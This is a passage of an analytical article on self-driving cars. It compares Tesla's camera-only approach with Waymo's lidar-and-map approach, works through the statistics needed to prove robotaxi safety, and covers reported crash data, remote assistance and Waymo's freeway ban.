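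Tesla's crashes illustrate what Dolgov has in mind. In 2016 and 2019, Teslas under the control of the company's driver-assistance system drove into the sides of white trailers in Florida. Miller writes that investigators found the vision systems had failed to detect the trailers against a bright sky. In October 2024 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began an investigation after four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. But a few crashes aren't enough to establish a crash rate, and people also crash in glare. A sensible driver who can't see slows down, and a camera-only car could do the same, so poor visibility might reduce its speed more than its safety.

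Cameras also differ from eyes. The eye has separate cells for dim and bright light, and Miller says cameras still can't match it in the dark. Drivers also hear sirens and feel the tyres lose their grip. Anyone arguing from human drivers to a camera-only car therefore has to show that the camera is as good as the eye and that the other senses don't matter much.

The onboard computer was another weak point. Musk said in 2019 that Teslas would have the hardware for full self-driving, but he has since acknowledged that cars with the computer of that period, Hardware 3, may never drive unsupervised. Tesla has promised a free replacement to owners who bought the self-driving package. It couldn't simply have installed a much bigger computer from the start, because power is scarce in an electric car. Tesla calculated in 2019 that a computer drawing one kilowatt could cut a car's range in slow city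 traffic by 25 per cent.

Musk also objected to detailed maps. He argued that if a car needs them, it will fail when the road changes, and if it doesn't, they are a waste of time. Waymo says it treats its map as a kind of memory, which lets the computer concentrate its processing on whatever is new, such as a detour. People do something similar on roads they know. Miller reports that Tesla has since added some mapping of its own.

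Tesla left out lidar partly because of cost. In 2019 a Waymo car might have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. A lidar unit for cars cost about $75,000 in 2007 but around $500 in large quantities by 2020, so cost is no longer a strong reason to leave it out.

Tesla began with a hundred times as much data as Waymo and much cheaper cars, yet Waymo ran a driverless service years earlier, so a shortage of miles can't be why Tesla was late. Waymo says that human drivers handle many rare situations without noticing, so a company discovers these situations only by removing the driver. But Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps and software, and no public comparison shows how much each contributed to Waymo's lead. The DARPA races are better evidence for the importance of software, because the sensors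 stayed roughly the same.

### Two hundred and forty million miles

Karpathy ended his talk with the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining failures. Tesla's cars had sent back pictures of overturned cars, cars in mid-air, and a truck carrying a truck carrying another truck. Each improvement in reliability requires examples of rarer events, which cars have to drive further to encounter. Simulated driving helps, but Karpathy pointed out that nobody can simulate a situation they haven't thought of.

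Proving that a car is safe has the same difficulty. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do:

1. About 40,000 people die on American roads in a year, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. That is one death for every 80 million miles.
2. If the company's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, their chance of covering *m* million miles without a death would be *e*^(−*m*/80).
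3. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is three times 80, or 240.

The company therefore needs 240 million miles without a death before it can say with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take 20,000 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet would take about 14 months at its spring 2026 pace, and Tesla's would take more than eight years at the pace of its best week up to mid-October.

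In practice the problem is worse, because one death makes the required distance longer, and the software keeps changing, so many of a fleet's miles were driven by software its cars no longer run. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises the issue of changing software in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. In July 2026 Tesla announced that its driverless taxis had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The website Live in the Future applied the same rule to a human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles and found that Tesla needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show a lower rate. Human drivers would have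 about a 35 per cent chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. Tesla's claim also depends on its own judgment of which incidents are "notable".

### Waymo's crashes and Tesla's

Waymo's driverless service is still much larger than Tesla's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compares their mileage using figures from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that collects the companies' own reports. Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, and Tesla's best week up to mid-October was 558,000. Musk had said the race "was never a real contest" because Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin in one week, but he was comparing Tesla's latest week with Waymo's second-quarter average there of 406,000 miles a week.

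Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. If they have kept that pace, they passed 350 million in mid-November. In June, Waymo was giving over 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities, far fewer than the 50 cities in Rodney Brooks's prediction. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't tell whether the total included miles with a human supervisor.

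Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which covers its miles up to June:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives. The ranges are approximate because they reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human figure. The range for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only three events.

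Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark varies widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. People don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

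Waymo wrote the comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, but its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can download the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which used the first 56.7 million miles, reported 91 per cent fewer airbag crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95 per cent interval from 76 to 98. An independent study of about 50 million miles also favoured Waymo, though by less, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

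David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than the same trip with a human driver. One reason to take him seriously is that taxis often drive empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. If that share held everywhere, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be about 1.3 per million passenger-carrying miles, still well below the human benchmark of 3.77.

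A more serious limitation is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and cars without modern safety features. Waymo's cars may be safer by a smaller margin when compared with a sober, attentive person in a new car. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Within those limits, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than the average driver does is very strong.

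The evidence on Tesla's robotaxis is thinner and harder to interpret. *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (EVXL, February 2026) reported a Bloomberg analysis that found 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. That is one crash every 57,000 miles, compared with Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for ordinary drivers. The comparison is partly unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies have to report almost any contact. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour. But Tesla's monitors may also have prevented some crashes, which would make the cars look safer than they are. Outsiders can't check the details because Tesla withholds its crash descriptions as confidential business information, according to Fortune (2026).

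Tesla's results have improved since. Its driverless total reached a million miles in September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In its first safety report on the service, published in October, Tesla said the cars had driven 3.1 million miles with no injuries or airbag deployments (summarised in DoNews, 2026, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. If its cars crashed at that rate, the chance of their having no injury crashes would be about one in 8,000.

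So if the count is complete, the lack of injuries is unlikely to be luck. For serious injuries, 3.1 million miles is still too short a distance to rule luck out. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, drivers would have had about 0.65 serious crashes over that distance, and about half the time they would have had none. Tesla can't yet show whether its safety curve flattens where Dolgov says it should. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post on a blog critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) also argues from federal reports that crashes of all kinds have recently risen faster than miles driven.

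### When the car asks for help

Driverless taxis still get help from people. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can send a question to a staff member, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path while the car steers itself. Reimer told Sataua that he wouldn't call this autonomous driving, only highly automated driving with a lot of people behind the scenes. Motorhead makes a similar complaint about Tesla, whose crash reports mention five interventions by remote operators.

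Remote help works well if few cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco hit about 130,000 customers and stranded Waymo's cars, according to Feedbagel's *Waymo's Commercial Lead Over Tesla in Autonomous Driving Is Decisive*. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 unlit intersections that day by treating them as four-way stops. But many cars also requested confirmation from a person, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Any one car rarely encounters an unlit traffic light, but in a blackout hundreds of cars encounter them at once. Crash statistics miss this kind of failure because a car stopped in the road may not injure anyone.

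Freeways have caused Waymo more lasting trouble. It began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 it withdrew from freeways nationwide because of problems in construction zones, and it gradually resumed trips from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to drive round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide for the second time in a year.

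Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. These failures fit Karpathy's side of the argument better than Dolgov's. Lidar can locate a traffic cone very precisely, so the cars probably had more trouble interpreting the cones than locating them. Karpathy had named construction sites as a place where a car must read signs and judge how to behave. A closed lane is also the kind of change that Musk thought would defeat a car with a map, though it isn't clear that Waymo's map played any part. The company knew about the problem in May and took corrective action, but its cars still drove into closed lanes in November.

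### The twenty-hour learner

Yann LeCun has often contrasted self-driving cars with teenagers, who he says learn to drive in about 20 hours. Dwarkesh Patel put the figure at ten hours. Official figures are higher. California requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice. Britain's driving agency says that people who pass its test have had, on average, about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice, and about half of all attempts fail.

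Passing the test doesn't make someone a safe driver either. Per mile, Americans aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as older drivers. A learner with 20 hours of practice can control the car and handle ordinary traffic, but usually with an adult in the next seat who does much the same job as Tesla's safety monitors. Forecasters who predict driverless taxis from that learner's ability are comparing a supervised demonstration with a deployed service.

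Teenagers clearly do learn from much less driving than the cars have needed, so a weaker version of the claim holds. At 40 miles an hour, the billion miles Tesla had collected by 2019 would take 25 million hours to drive. That is more than 370,000 times the 67 hours of a British learner, and Tesla's cars still needed a supervisor. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because Tesla trained its networks on selected clips rather than every mile, and because the learner has already spent sixteen years or more seeing and moving.

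Human drivers also cope better with some situations they haven't practised. A new driver who has never seen a closed freeway lane can usually work out what the cones and flashing lights mean. Waymo's cars had driven over 271 million miles by the time three of them entered the closure at Burlingame. But people also drive into construction zones, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often.
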